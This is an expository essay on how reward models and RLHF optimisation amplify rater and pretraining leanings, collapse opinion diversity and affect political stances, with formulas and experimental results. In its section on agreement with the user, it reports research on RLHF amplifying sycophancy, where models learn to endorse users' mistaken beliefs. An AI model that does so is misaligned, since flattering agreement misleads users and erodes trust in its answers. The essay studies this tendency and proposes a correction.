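Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it is built on rather than from raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten open reward models built on two families of language model, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. One developer had trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave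 its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". More generally, Llama-based reward models favoured words about individual achievement and Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships. The underlying language models had the same leanings before any reward training.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both Gemma and Llama on identical data. The gap narrowed early in training but never closed with 77,000 preference pairs. About 100,000 pairs were enough to bring Gemma and Llama together, but neither matched a third family, Qwen. These results concern single words and may not carry over to stances on policies such as rent caps, and a company with millions of comparisons might well erase such differences. On a contested question, however, raters' choices partly cancel out, which leaves less evidence to override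 the reward model's initial leaning.

### Whether it matters who the raters are

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of the raters directly. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts. They then used DPO to train seven models on the ratings of one group at a time, with equal amounts of data from each group, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

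Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. White raters' data produced a similar advantage over Black raters' data, and models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Conservative and Black participants had nonetheless given higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberal and White participants. This is possible because DPO learns from the contrast between answers, so a group that rates everything generously doesn't necessarily teach a model more of the quality being rated.

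The differences are modest, and people within each group often disagreed with one another. Their agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Even a model trained only on liberals' ratings therefore combines the judgments of people who disagree.

How disagreement was handled mattered more than which group was chosen. Training on every individual rating cut toxicity by 0.242, training on the majority's verdict for each answer cut it by 0.158, and training only on unanimous verdicts cut it by 0.039. The last result is a weak test of requiring unanimity, because raters disagreed about 85% of the answers, which must have left little data. Averaging the ratings for each answer cut toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping them all, so the advantage over majority voting doesn't come only from having more examples.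 In the 40/40/20 case above, a developer who collected many judgments on each pair and kept only the majority's choice would turn every 60/40 result into a unanimous one, and the reward model would then learn a lead far larger than 0.405.

Ali and colleagues measured tone and toxicity, not stances, so their experiment doesn't establish that liberal raters produce a model with liberal opinions, though it makes some influence of that kind plausible. The question is hard to study in commercial models because companies seldom publish who their current raters are or how they settle disagreements.

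### A preference for the familiar

Raters may also share preferences that have nothing to do with politics. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people prefer text that reads as typical, and that their judgments carry this "typicality bias" into the reward:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref is a base model, whose probability for the answer measures how typical it is, and ε is noise. To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. Moving an answer from one standard deviation less typical than its rival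 to one standard deviation more typical raised its chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

In four other datasets, the preferred answer was also the more typical one 52% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The effect was weakest for summaries. Not all of this is evidence about people, because GPT-4 made the judgments in one of the four datasets and those in another came from a mixture of sources. Two equally correct answers can also differ in quality. Fluent, well-organised writing may be both more typical and more helpful, in which case part of α measures quality rather than familiarity.

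If α is positive, the optimum of RLHF raises the starting model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/λ, which makes common answers more common when several are equally useful. The estimate of 0.57 doesn't give the size of this effect, because it uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

For contested questions, the theory suggests that when raters' values cancel out, the more familiar answer gets the higher reward. That answer could be a stock partisan argument or a stock survey of both sides, depending on the pre-training text. Nobody has measured α on political questions. Larger datasets would not remove the bias. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) observe in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that both this result and the Borda result concern the target of the training objective, not errors from having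 too little data.

Replacing human raters with models doesn't obviously help either. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that model judges favour text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly changes which text the model prefers when judging.

Style matters too. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a modest preference for longer answers in human preference data and a slight one for a positive tone, but whether an answer was a refusal did little to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. This is some evidence against the idea that ordinary preference data drive out neutral answers by penalising refusals, although other datasets may differ. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models often relied on stylistic features more heavily than the human choices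 in their training data warranted, so they can exaggerate small preferences like these. Confident wording may earn extra reward in the same way.

### Agreement with the user

According to the evidence collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), whether an answer matches the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer. This preference favours whichever side the user has taken, so it can push a model toward rent caps in one conversation and away from them in the next. Including equal numbers of prompts from each side in the preference data would not cancel this effect.

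Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training strengthens this tendency. They study users with false beliefs, so that an answer either agrees with the user or corrects them. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree. Let M_A be the average of e^{r/λ} over the agreeing answers, and M_C the same average over the correcting ones. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, the share of agreeing answers changes by

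$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(M_A - M_C)}{p\,M_A + (1-p)\,M_C}$$

Agreement therefore grows exactly when M_A is larger than M_C. It hardly changes if p is close to 0 or 1, so a starting model that almost always corrects a particular mistake is fairly unlikely to learn to endorse it.

When optimisation is weak, the condition reduces to whether agreeing answers have the higher average reward, but when it is strong, a few very high scores can outweigh a lower average. Suppose that every correcting answer scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Agreeing answers then average only 0.3. With weak optimisation (λ = 10), M_A is 1.04 and M_C is 1.11, so training reduces agreement. With stronger optimisation (λ = 1), they are 2.91 and 2.72, so training on the same reward model increases agreement.

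Shapira and colleagues also trace the average gap back to the raters. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the data, agreeing answers have the higher average reward when the average log-odds of raters preferring them to correcting answers are positive. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. For example, if raters preferred the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, agreeing answers would win 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average log-odds would be slightly negative.

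In one experiment, several public reward models scored answers to factual questions to which a user's mistaken belief had been added. Each prompt had 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several sampled answers increased agreement as the number of samples grew, and on the remaining prompts it reduced agreement, as the theory predicts.

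A rater or reward model that can recognise the right answer to a factual question has a basis for marking down a response that agrees with a mistaken user. It has no such basis on rent caps, so the tilt toward agreement could well be more common there, but the experiment didn't include contested questions. It also doesn't show how often commercial reward models have the same tilt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the tilt is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people then reward their own opinions. If they are right, a company that trains on its users' ratings runs a greater risk of this tilt than one that hires independent raters.

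Their correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer. For each prompt, the penalty is λ ln(M_A/M_C) if that is positive, and zero otherwise. In the example with λ = 1, it is 0.07. This returns the share of agreeing answers exactly to that of the starting model, and they prove that no other policy meeting this limit stays closer to the ordinary RLHF result. A developer would probably use a single penalty for all prompts, because calculating one for each prompt takes too much computation.

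The paper doesn't test the correction in training. The correction also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build when a stance is implicit or an answer endorses it only softly. Nor does it settle how much a model should agree with users on a contested question. The penalty stops training from making a model more deferential, but a starting model that already agrees with most of its users would continue to do so.

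## How optimisation enlarges a small lean

If a reward model scores one answer slightly above another, the fine-tuned model may give that answer nearly every time. How often it does so depends on the KL coefficient λ and the starting model, and the objective of preference fine-tuning is simple enough to calculate this frequency exactly.

### The exact optimum

Take a single prompt, and let π_ref(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y. The objective, average reward minus λ times the KL divergence, is highest when the new model's probabilities are

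$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}, \qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\lambda}$$

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = λ log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\lambda\log Z-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

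The term λ log Z does not depend on the new model. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is π = π*.

The first factor, π_ref(y), is the starting model's probability of giving answer y. If two answers earn the same reward, one that was twice as likely as the other before fine-tuning is still twice as likely afterwards. The second factor, e^{r(y)/λ}, grows with the answer's reward. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by 1, its odds over the other are multiplied by about 2.7 when λ is 1, and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

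With only two answers, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is the log-odds of the raters' choices. If a share p of raters prefers the first answer, training multiplies its starting odds by (p/(1−p))^{1/λ}. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive an equivalent result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and give the usual range of λ as 0.01 to 0.1. At those values, the multiplier is the raters' odds raised to a power between 10 and 100.

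The rent-cap example shows how optimisation enlarges a modest lead in reward. Only 20% of raters ranked the balanced answer first, yet its reward was 0.405 higher than each rival's. The table gives the share of the trained model's answers at the optimum. The last two columns cover a case with only two answers, equally common before training.

| λ | Balanced answer, starting at 33% | Balanced answer, starting at 10% | Answer that 51% of raters prefer | Answer that 80% of raters prefer |
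|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 14% | 51% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 20% | 52% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 86% | 60% | 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 98% | almost 100% |

At λ = 0.1 and with equal starting shares, the pro and con answers together make up only 3% of the output, even though 80% of raters ranked one of them first. If the starting model seldom gives the balanced answer, that answer still becomes the most common, but more slowly. When it starts with a 10% share, it overtakes each of the other answers once λ falls below about 0.27.

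Strong optimisation also magnifies the effect of accidents in how the developer collected the comparisons. When 55% of raters favoured the pro side, adding a refusal to the answers being compared gave the balanced answer the top score instead of the pro answer. At λ = 0.1, the model would go from giving the pro answer about 75% of the time to giving the balanced answer about 97% of the time, even though it would almost never refuse.

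These percentages assume that the scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, so readers can't calculate the amount of sharpening from a published λ unless they also know the scale of the rewards. The formula describes the end point of training, which a real run may not reach.

### What causes the collapse

Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty is to blame. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which studies models that grade the steps of a solution, treats the penalty as a safeguard. It proves that any answer with some probability at the start keeps some probability at the optimum, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but the remaining probability can be too small to matter in practice. When 80% of raters prefer one answer and the penalty's weight λ is 0.1, the other answer keeps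 a probability of about one in a million.

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead blames maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the outcome's current probability, so that rarer outcomes receive a larger reward. The model then produces outcomes in proportion to their original rewards even without a penalty, and a KL penalty is needed only to control how close the model stays to its starting point.

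The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the ordinary penalty does preserve some variety, though much less at the usual settings than a different penalty could. As its weight λ approaches zero, only the highest-scoring answer survives. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) cites a paper by GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) titled *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*, and the formula supports that description. If the optimum gives one answer a 97% share, a better optimisation algorithm will only bring the model closer to that share.

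### Collapse with a perfect reward model

Better preference data would not solve the problem either. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which minority preferences have almost no influence on the trained model. They find that even if the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly, RLHF with two possible answers reproduces the raters' split in general only if λ is 1 and the starting model gives both answers equally often.

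Any lean in the starting model carries over into the trained model. Suppose 70% of raters prefer an answer that the starting model gives only 1% of the time. At λ = 1, the trained model gives it 2.3% of the time. A smaller λ would let the raters' majority overcome the starting lean, but it would also exaggerate that majority. Xiao and colleagues prove that replacing the KL divergence with other divergences from the same general family doesn't remove the bias.

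They also checked whether real models start out lopsided. They sampled pairs of answers from Llama 2 7B and from OPT 1.3B, an older open model, and compared the probabilities of the two answers in each pair. One answer was often overwhelmingly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much less extreme. They suspect that length is responsible, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so it shrinks rapidly as the text grows.

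This evidence is about individual texts, so it doesn't establish that starting models have lopsided stances. A model can express support for rent caps in millions of different wordings, and the probability of that stance is the sum of their probabilities. An essay for rent caps and an essay against them may differ in probability by a factor of a billion even if the model takes each side half the time.

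Xiao and colleagues' remedy is to find a term R(π) which, when added to the reward, makes the model's probabilities match the reward model's preferences, so that π(y) is proportional to e^{r(y)}. The conditions for a maximum lead to a differential equation:

$$\pi R''(\pi)+2R'(\pi)+\frac{1}{\pi}=0$$

Its solution is −log π, plus terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −log π is the entropy of the model's answers, so the method replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety. Xiao and colleagues call this preference matching. Under it, a 51/49 split among raters produces a 51/49 split in the model's answers.

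A language model that matches the reward model can still depart from the raters' first choices, however. In the rent-cap example, preference matching would give the balanced answer 43% of the time and each partisan answer 29%, although only 20% of raters ranked the balanced answer first and 40% ranked each partisan answer first. This difference arises before optimisation begins, because the Borda rule behind the scores favours the balanced answer.

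Including the starting model in the objective also keeps the text fluent. When it was left out, OPT 1.3B wrote largely unnatural text, with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable each token is) of 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy bonus only to answers whose probability under the starting model exceeds a threshold, and keep the ordinary penalty for the rest.

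This conditional version reduced the mismatch between the trained model's and the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama 2 7B (at λ = 1) and 41% for OPT 1.3B (at λ = 0.1). At λ = 0.1, the best reduction for Llama was 13%. But the output became less varied by Xiao and colleagues' own measure, entropy, which fell from 1.05 to 0.79 for Llama and from 1.85 to 1.71 for OPT, perhaps because the method concentrates on answers above the threshold. The experiments used HH-RLHF, whose prompts are mostly ordinary requests to an assistant, so they also do not directly test contested questions.

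### Separate controls for variety and closeness

Slocum and colleagues keep the starting model but weaken its link to variety. The KL penalty combines two terms:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=H(\pi)+\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

H(π), the entropy, rewards variety, and the sum rewards answers that the starting model considers likely. Ordinary RLHF multiplies both by the same λ. Soft Preference Learning, the method of Slocum and colleagues, gives the entropy a weight λ_H and the closeness term a separate weight λ_C. The optimum becomes

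$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\lambda_C/\lambda_H}\,e^{r(y)/\lambda_H}$$

With λ_C at 0.1 and λ_H at 0.2, the balanced answer on rent caps reaches 79% from an equal start, compared with 97% under ordinary RLHF at λ = 0.1. From a 10% start it reaches 64%, compared with 86%. Raising λ_H to 1 lowers the shares to 43% and 39%. At that setting, the trained model nearly matches the reward model's preferences regardless of its starting point, but the starting model also has little influence on the wording. Slocum and colleagues found that quality declined at such high ratios of λ_H to λ_C and intermediate ratios worked best.

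Slocum and colleagues tested the DPO version of Soft Preference Learning on Mistral 7B. Their closest test to contested questions used the 60 statements of the Political Compass, an online political quiz. Each model wrote 32 open-ended responses to each statement, and GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each response agreed or disagreed. Doubling the weight on entropy widened the spread of stances about as much as sampling from an ordinary DPO model at a temperature of 1.4. At that temperature, one of the DPO model's published responses breaks down into fragments of code and foreign words. The Soft Preference Learning samples remain readable, although one relies on a garbled quotation attributed to the philosopher Frantz Fanon. The researchers did not compare the stances with those of any population, so the test shows more variety but not proportional representation.

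### When sharpening helps

Sharpening is useful when disagreement between raters comes from mistakes. The disagreement rate in HH-RLHF is 37%, and Slocum and colleagues cite work that attributes much of it to random noise. If 63% of raters recognise the better answer and the rest choose the worse one by mistake, a model that gives the better answer 63% of the time reproduces those mistakes. Strong optimisation removes them, as a majority vote would.

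Slocum and colleagues' results on school mathematics fit this account. On the easier problems, ordinary DPO found the right answer on 34% of single attempts, compared with 22–24% for Soft Preference Learning. Variety helped only on the hardest problems with many attempts, where at least one of 128 attempts succeeded on 58% of problems with Soft Preference Learning and 49% with DPO.

There is no comparable gain when raters disagree about rent caps because their values differ. But a developer normally sets one λ for all prompts, and the reward model can't separate disagreement caused by carelessness from disagreement caused by politics. Xiao and colleagues therefore call for preference matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinion. A developer would have to identify those prompts, and many questions involve both fact and opinion. Whether rent caps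 reduce construction is largely an empirical question, but how to weigh that against the security of existing tenants depends on values.

### Eleven mixtures of opinion

The formula assumes that training reaches its optimum, so it needs testing against real training runs. Liu and colleagues varied the opinions in the training data directly. They chose OpinionQA survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups fall on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans (200 questions), college graduates and people with no more than a high-school education (156), and evangelical Protestants and everyone else (104). They used half the questions for training, in 25 rewordings each, and held back the rest.

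For each pair of groups, the researchers built 11 datasets in which the first group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10%. They trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) along five paths, with balanced data in every stage before the last. They then calculated how often each model's most probable option on a question matched the first group's answer rather than the second's.

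Amplification is the model's lean minus the lean in its data, in percentage points. If 60% of the examples are Democratic and the model sides with Democrats on 75% of questions, amplification is 15 points. A negative score means the model leaned less than its data. The table averages the published scores over the three models and the three pairs of groups, and the maximum possible average is 25.

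| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On questions the data covered, 44 of the 45 combinations of model, path and group pair amplified the data's lean. The amplification persisted when Liu and colleagues added five general-knowledge examples for every opinion, and when they started from instruction-tuned models. On questions the data did not cover, the models still leaned the same way as their data, but only two of the 45 combinations amplified the lean. A developer's preference data will seldom include every issue users raise, so the weaker effect may be more typical.

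Part of the amplification comes from scoring only the model's top answer. Suppose SFT reproduces a 60/40 mixture exactly, and the model gives the Democratic answer a 60% probability on every question. It would score 100% Democratic, because that answer is always its top choice. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification remained but was smaller on every path, with the largest drop for SFT.

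Another weakness is that the models had apparently learned, at least in part, to prefer high or low option numbers. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the relationship between the data and the model's lean reversed too in most cases. A preference for certain option numbers could also carry over to new survey questions, even in a model with no general political outlook. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how training magnifies an imbalance in data than of how models acquire values.

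### Where theory and experiment part

For DPO, Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.1. If 60% of the pairs favour the Democratic answer and the model initially gives both answers equal probability, the formula predicts a 98% probability for the Democratic answer. The Llama model trained this way favoured the Democratic answer on 75% of covered questions, clearly above 60% but well below the prediction. Some of the shortfall may come from chance, because a 60/40 mixture over the whole dataset doesn't guarantee that split on each question.

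Chance imbalances may also explain why Liu and colleagues found high confidence after DPO on a balanced dataset. They measured confidence on a scale from 0, when all options are equally probable, to 1, when one option has all the probability. Confidence was below 0.25 after SFT but about 0.7 after DPO, although the formula predicts that DPO changes nothing when pairs are balanced, because there is no reward gap. However, the 25 rewordings of a question cannot divide evenly between two groups, and a split of 15 to 10 is enough for a 98% probability at λ = 0.1. A dataset that is balanced overall can therefore produce high confidence on each question.

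GRPO departs furthest from the theory. Liu and colleagues ran it without a KL penalty, so the optimal policy is to give the majority's answer every time, yet the two training paths that ended in GRPO amplified the lean least. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO provides little training signal when nearly all eight answers sampled for a prompt choose the same option, because those answers earn similar rewards. DPO makes a model more confident, which weakens the signal further and would explain why the path with DPO before GRPO had the lowest score.

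Having a model reason before it answers also reduced amplification. In these runs, the SFT and DPO examples included a short argument for the assigned answer, written by GPT-5.4, and the models wrote their own reasoning during GRPO and testing. Their leans then rose roughly in line with the lean in the data. However, once a model had written out its argument, its confidence in the final option was close to 1, even when the data was balanced.

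### Undoing a lean

In the experiment that began with 11 slanted copies of Llama 3.1 8B, balanced SFT data removed any lean, but balanced DPO data did not. The formula explains the DPO result and predicts roughly how much opposing data is needed. Offsetting a 99-to-1 lean takes a reward gap of λ ln 99 in the other direction, or 0.46 at λ = 0.1, which means 61% of the pairs must favour the opposing side. For a 999-to-1 lean, the share is 67%. In the experiment, the fully Republican copy became even-handed when 70% of the pairs favoured Democratic answers, and the fully Democratic copy changed sides as the share favouring Republican answers rose from 60% to 70%.

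GRPO did not move the fully Republican copy even when Liu and colleagues rewarded only Democratic answers, presumably because the copy hardly ever produced one to reward. PPO had similar difficulty with models that declined to take sides. Combining DPO and GRPO generally made leans even more persistent. When GRPO came last, 4 of the 11 Llama copies, 5 Qwen copies and 8 OLMo copies did not become even-handed with any mixture in that final stage. The path that amplified new data least therefore also preserved existing leans best.

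Two models with the same lean may also differ in how easily someone can change it. Liu and colleagues tried five interventions on 297 trained copies of each base model and recorded the flip rate, the share of answers that switched from the favoured group's position to the other group's. Two interventions altered the prompt: one stated that other people or researchers give the opposing answer, and the other ordered the model to output that answer. A third added a steering vector to the model's internal activity. The last two changed the weights, one by halving the effect of the final training stage and the other by fine-tuning on 40 opposing examples. The table gives the results for OLMo 2 7B on party questions.

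| Lean after the first stage | Opposing answer endorsed | Ordered to switch | Steering vector | Final stage halved | 40 opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, and later stages kept it | 2% | 6% | 11% | 2% | 26% |
| Clear, but later stages changed it | 1% | 7% | 37% | 38% | 64% |
| Neutral | 10% | 38% | 36% | 11% | 37% |

Models with a clear lean after their first stage of training resisted the two prompts, even if later training had changed that lean. However, these changed leans were easy to undo by altering the weights. The other two base models showed the same patterns, except that the effect of the steering vector varied. Ordering a model to output a particular number tests its obedience at least as much as the stability of its stance, so the endorsement figures are the better guide to how a model responds to social pressure.

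Leans can also pass to other models through data that contain no opinions. Liu and colleagues had slanted Llama models, the teachers, answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets of ordinary tasks: resolving ambiguous pronouns, general knowledge and school mathematics. They trained three smaller models, the students, on the answers, then compared students whose teachers favoured opposite groups. On covered opinion questions, the rates at which the two kinds of teacher sided with the first group differed by an average of 62.8 percentage points. The students' rates differed by an average of 1.5 to 5.6 points, no more than a tenth of the teachers' difference, and always in the same direction. The transfer occurred with all three kinds of task, including mathematics with free-form solutions, so a habit of choosing certain option numbers cannot fully explain it.

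## Whether the range of views shrinks or moves into one answer

Strong optimisation can make a model give the same kind of answer almost every time. How much this narrows the range of views depends on what the answer contains. A model that always argues for rent caps leaves out the case against them, but one that always sets out both sides may show each reader more views than a base model would. Researchers disagree about which description fits fine-tuned models better.

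### Survey answers crowd onto one option

The OpinionQA questions, which several experiments above relied on, come from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, along with the answers of Americans in 60 demographic groups. They asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs the same questions and recorded the probability each model gave to each option. They then scored how closely each model's distribution of answers matched each group's. Identical distributions score 1, and the score falls the further probability would have to move along the answer scale to make the two distributions identical.

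The base model davinci matched political moderates best, at 0.79. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, matched liberals best, but only at 0.72. It matched all five ideological groups less well than davinci, with the largest drop for very conservative people, from 0.77 to 0.66. On most questions it put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, such as approving of Joe Biden. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers resembled the most common opinions of liberals and moderates and left out the disagreement within each group. AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to the base models, so human feedback did not always have this effect.

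The score favours models that spread their probability. Suppose people divide 40/30/20/10 over the four options of an ordered scale. A model that gives each option 25%, without using any information about people's views, scores 0.83, while a model that puts all its probability on the most common answer scores 0.67. Davinci's closer match is therefore weak evidence that it represented the public. The concentration on one option is a sounder finding because it doesn't depend on the score.

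Even so, the multiple-choice format leaves little room for a balanced answer, and refusal rates were as low as 1–2%. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether their results apply to free-form text. Later work has found similar concentration in newer models, but also reasons to doubt that concentration always means a loss of views.

### Sameness outside opinion surveys

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, isolated the effect of preference training better than Santurkar and colleagues could, by comparing five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. In most pairs, both models had already been trained to follow instructions, and only one was then trained on human or AI preferences.

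One task asked models for the colour a simulated person associates with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". Each of 150 simulated people answered twice for each of 199 words. In a population with diverse concepts, people differ from one another more than they differ from themselves on a second try. The measure of this gap was 15.82 for human participants, and no model scored as high. Preference training lowered the models' scores by about 0.5 on average, which is statistically clear but small compared with the human figure.

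The other task asked which of two things is more similar to a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Murthy and colleagues used the answers to estimate the probability that a population holds more than one concept of each item. For humans, this was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Preference training lowered the probability for models by about 0.08, except in the Gemma models. The models also didn't show the increase from animals to politicians seen in humans. The researchers speculate that developers may target political concepts in training, but they didn't test this. Judging whether two politicians are alike is also different from taking a stance on an issue such as immigration.

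A larger study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), collected 26,000 real user queries with no single right answer and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. Each model answered every query 50 times. The researchers turned the answers into vectors and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a query exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models once produced the same self-help motto word for word.

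These numbers look less dramatic beside a suitable comparison. Randomly paired answers to different queries score only 0.1 to 0.2, but they share no topic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers that responded to the same query with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-query pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models' answers are therefore still more alike than this comparison would predict, but by much less than the first comparison suggested.

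Nobody knows how varied people's answers to these queries would be. In the original data, 90% of the metaphors about time compared it to a river, but people have made that comparison since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but abandoned the comparison with models because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

Most of the queries in *Artificial Hivemind* ask for creative writing, so its evidence about contested questions is only indirect. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites more direct evidence from Röttger and colleagues (2026), who found that models from different providers lean the same way on political topics. This shared lean may come from shared pre-training text as well as from fine-tuning.

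### Knowing a distribution without sampling from it

A model may also still be able to describe a range of opinions that its individual answers no longer show. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this with GPT-4o. They told it to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, one answer per call, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked for the whole distribution in one call, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

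They then used 100 OpinionQA questions. The usual way to simulate a survey is to give the model a series of personas, each with an age, sex, race, education, income and party, and collect one answer from each. The resulting distribution differed from Pew's by 0.46 on average, meaning 46% of the simulated answers would have to change to match the real ones. Asking GPT-4o once to estimate how the public would answer cut the difference to 0.22. The direct estimate also did better than personas copied from the actual Pew respondents.

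For 57% of the persona-question pairs tested, the model gave the same answer in all 50 repeated calls. A real person with a settled view on abortion would also repeat it, so this consistency is not necessarily a fault. The problem is that the combined answers of 100 different personas did not resemble the public's.

To test whether fine-tuning was responsible, Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five artificial distributions. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. The error also grew at every post-training stage of OLMo 2. Continued pre-training of Qwen2.5 on code did not increase the error, so additional training alone does not explain the rise. However, these comparisons used choices with stated probabilities, not opinions, and choosing at random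 on request is a separate skill that people also lack. The OpinionQA part of the study did not include a base model.

Fine-tuning can leave a model's answers about as varied as people's. Skobelev and colleagues gave four small instruction-tuned models questions from three large social surveys. They calculated the probability that two of a model's answers match and divided it by the probability that two people's answers match. If a population splits evenly between two options, two of its members agree half the time, so a model that always picks the same option has a ratio of 2. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, depending on the survey, and the fourth started near the human level of 1.

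The excess variety appeared in a different task, writing short programs, where the two Qwen models produced more varied programs than people did and the two Gemma models produced less varied ones. But the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the extra variety may come from wrong answers. For opinions, the study supports the claim that the range narrows in most of the models tested.

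It also found that the narrowing can be reversed. After supervised fine-tuning on about 3,000 human survey answers, all four models had median ratios within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. But small amounts of data could make the narrowing worse. The model that started near the human level became much too uniform early in training before it recovered. A ratio of 1 means only that a model's answers are as varied as people's, and the model could still have the wrong opinions.

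### Several views in one answer

The main argument that fine-tuning loses little comes from Lake and colleagues, who compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. They accept that answers to the same question become more alike. On controversial questions, the average vocabulary overlap between two answers rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model, where 1 means both use the same set of words. But the chat model's answers were also much longer, averaging 412 words against 37. Lake and colleagues argue that much of the base model's variety was either useless or reappeared within these longer answers.

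To test this, they looked for information that the base model gave and the chat model left out. They used 50 open-ended questions, such as who was the greatest woman in history, and drew five base answers for each chat answer. They measured coverage in two ways. The first was the number of words the two answers shared, divided by the number of words that appeared in either. For the second, GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5 how fully the chat answer contained the base answer's information. GPT-4 also rated how helpful the base answer was.

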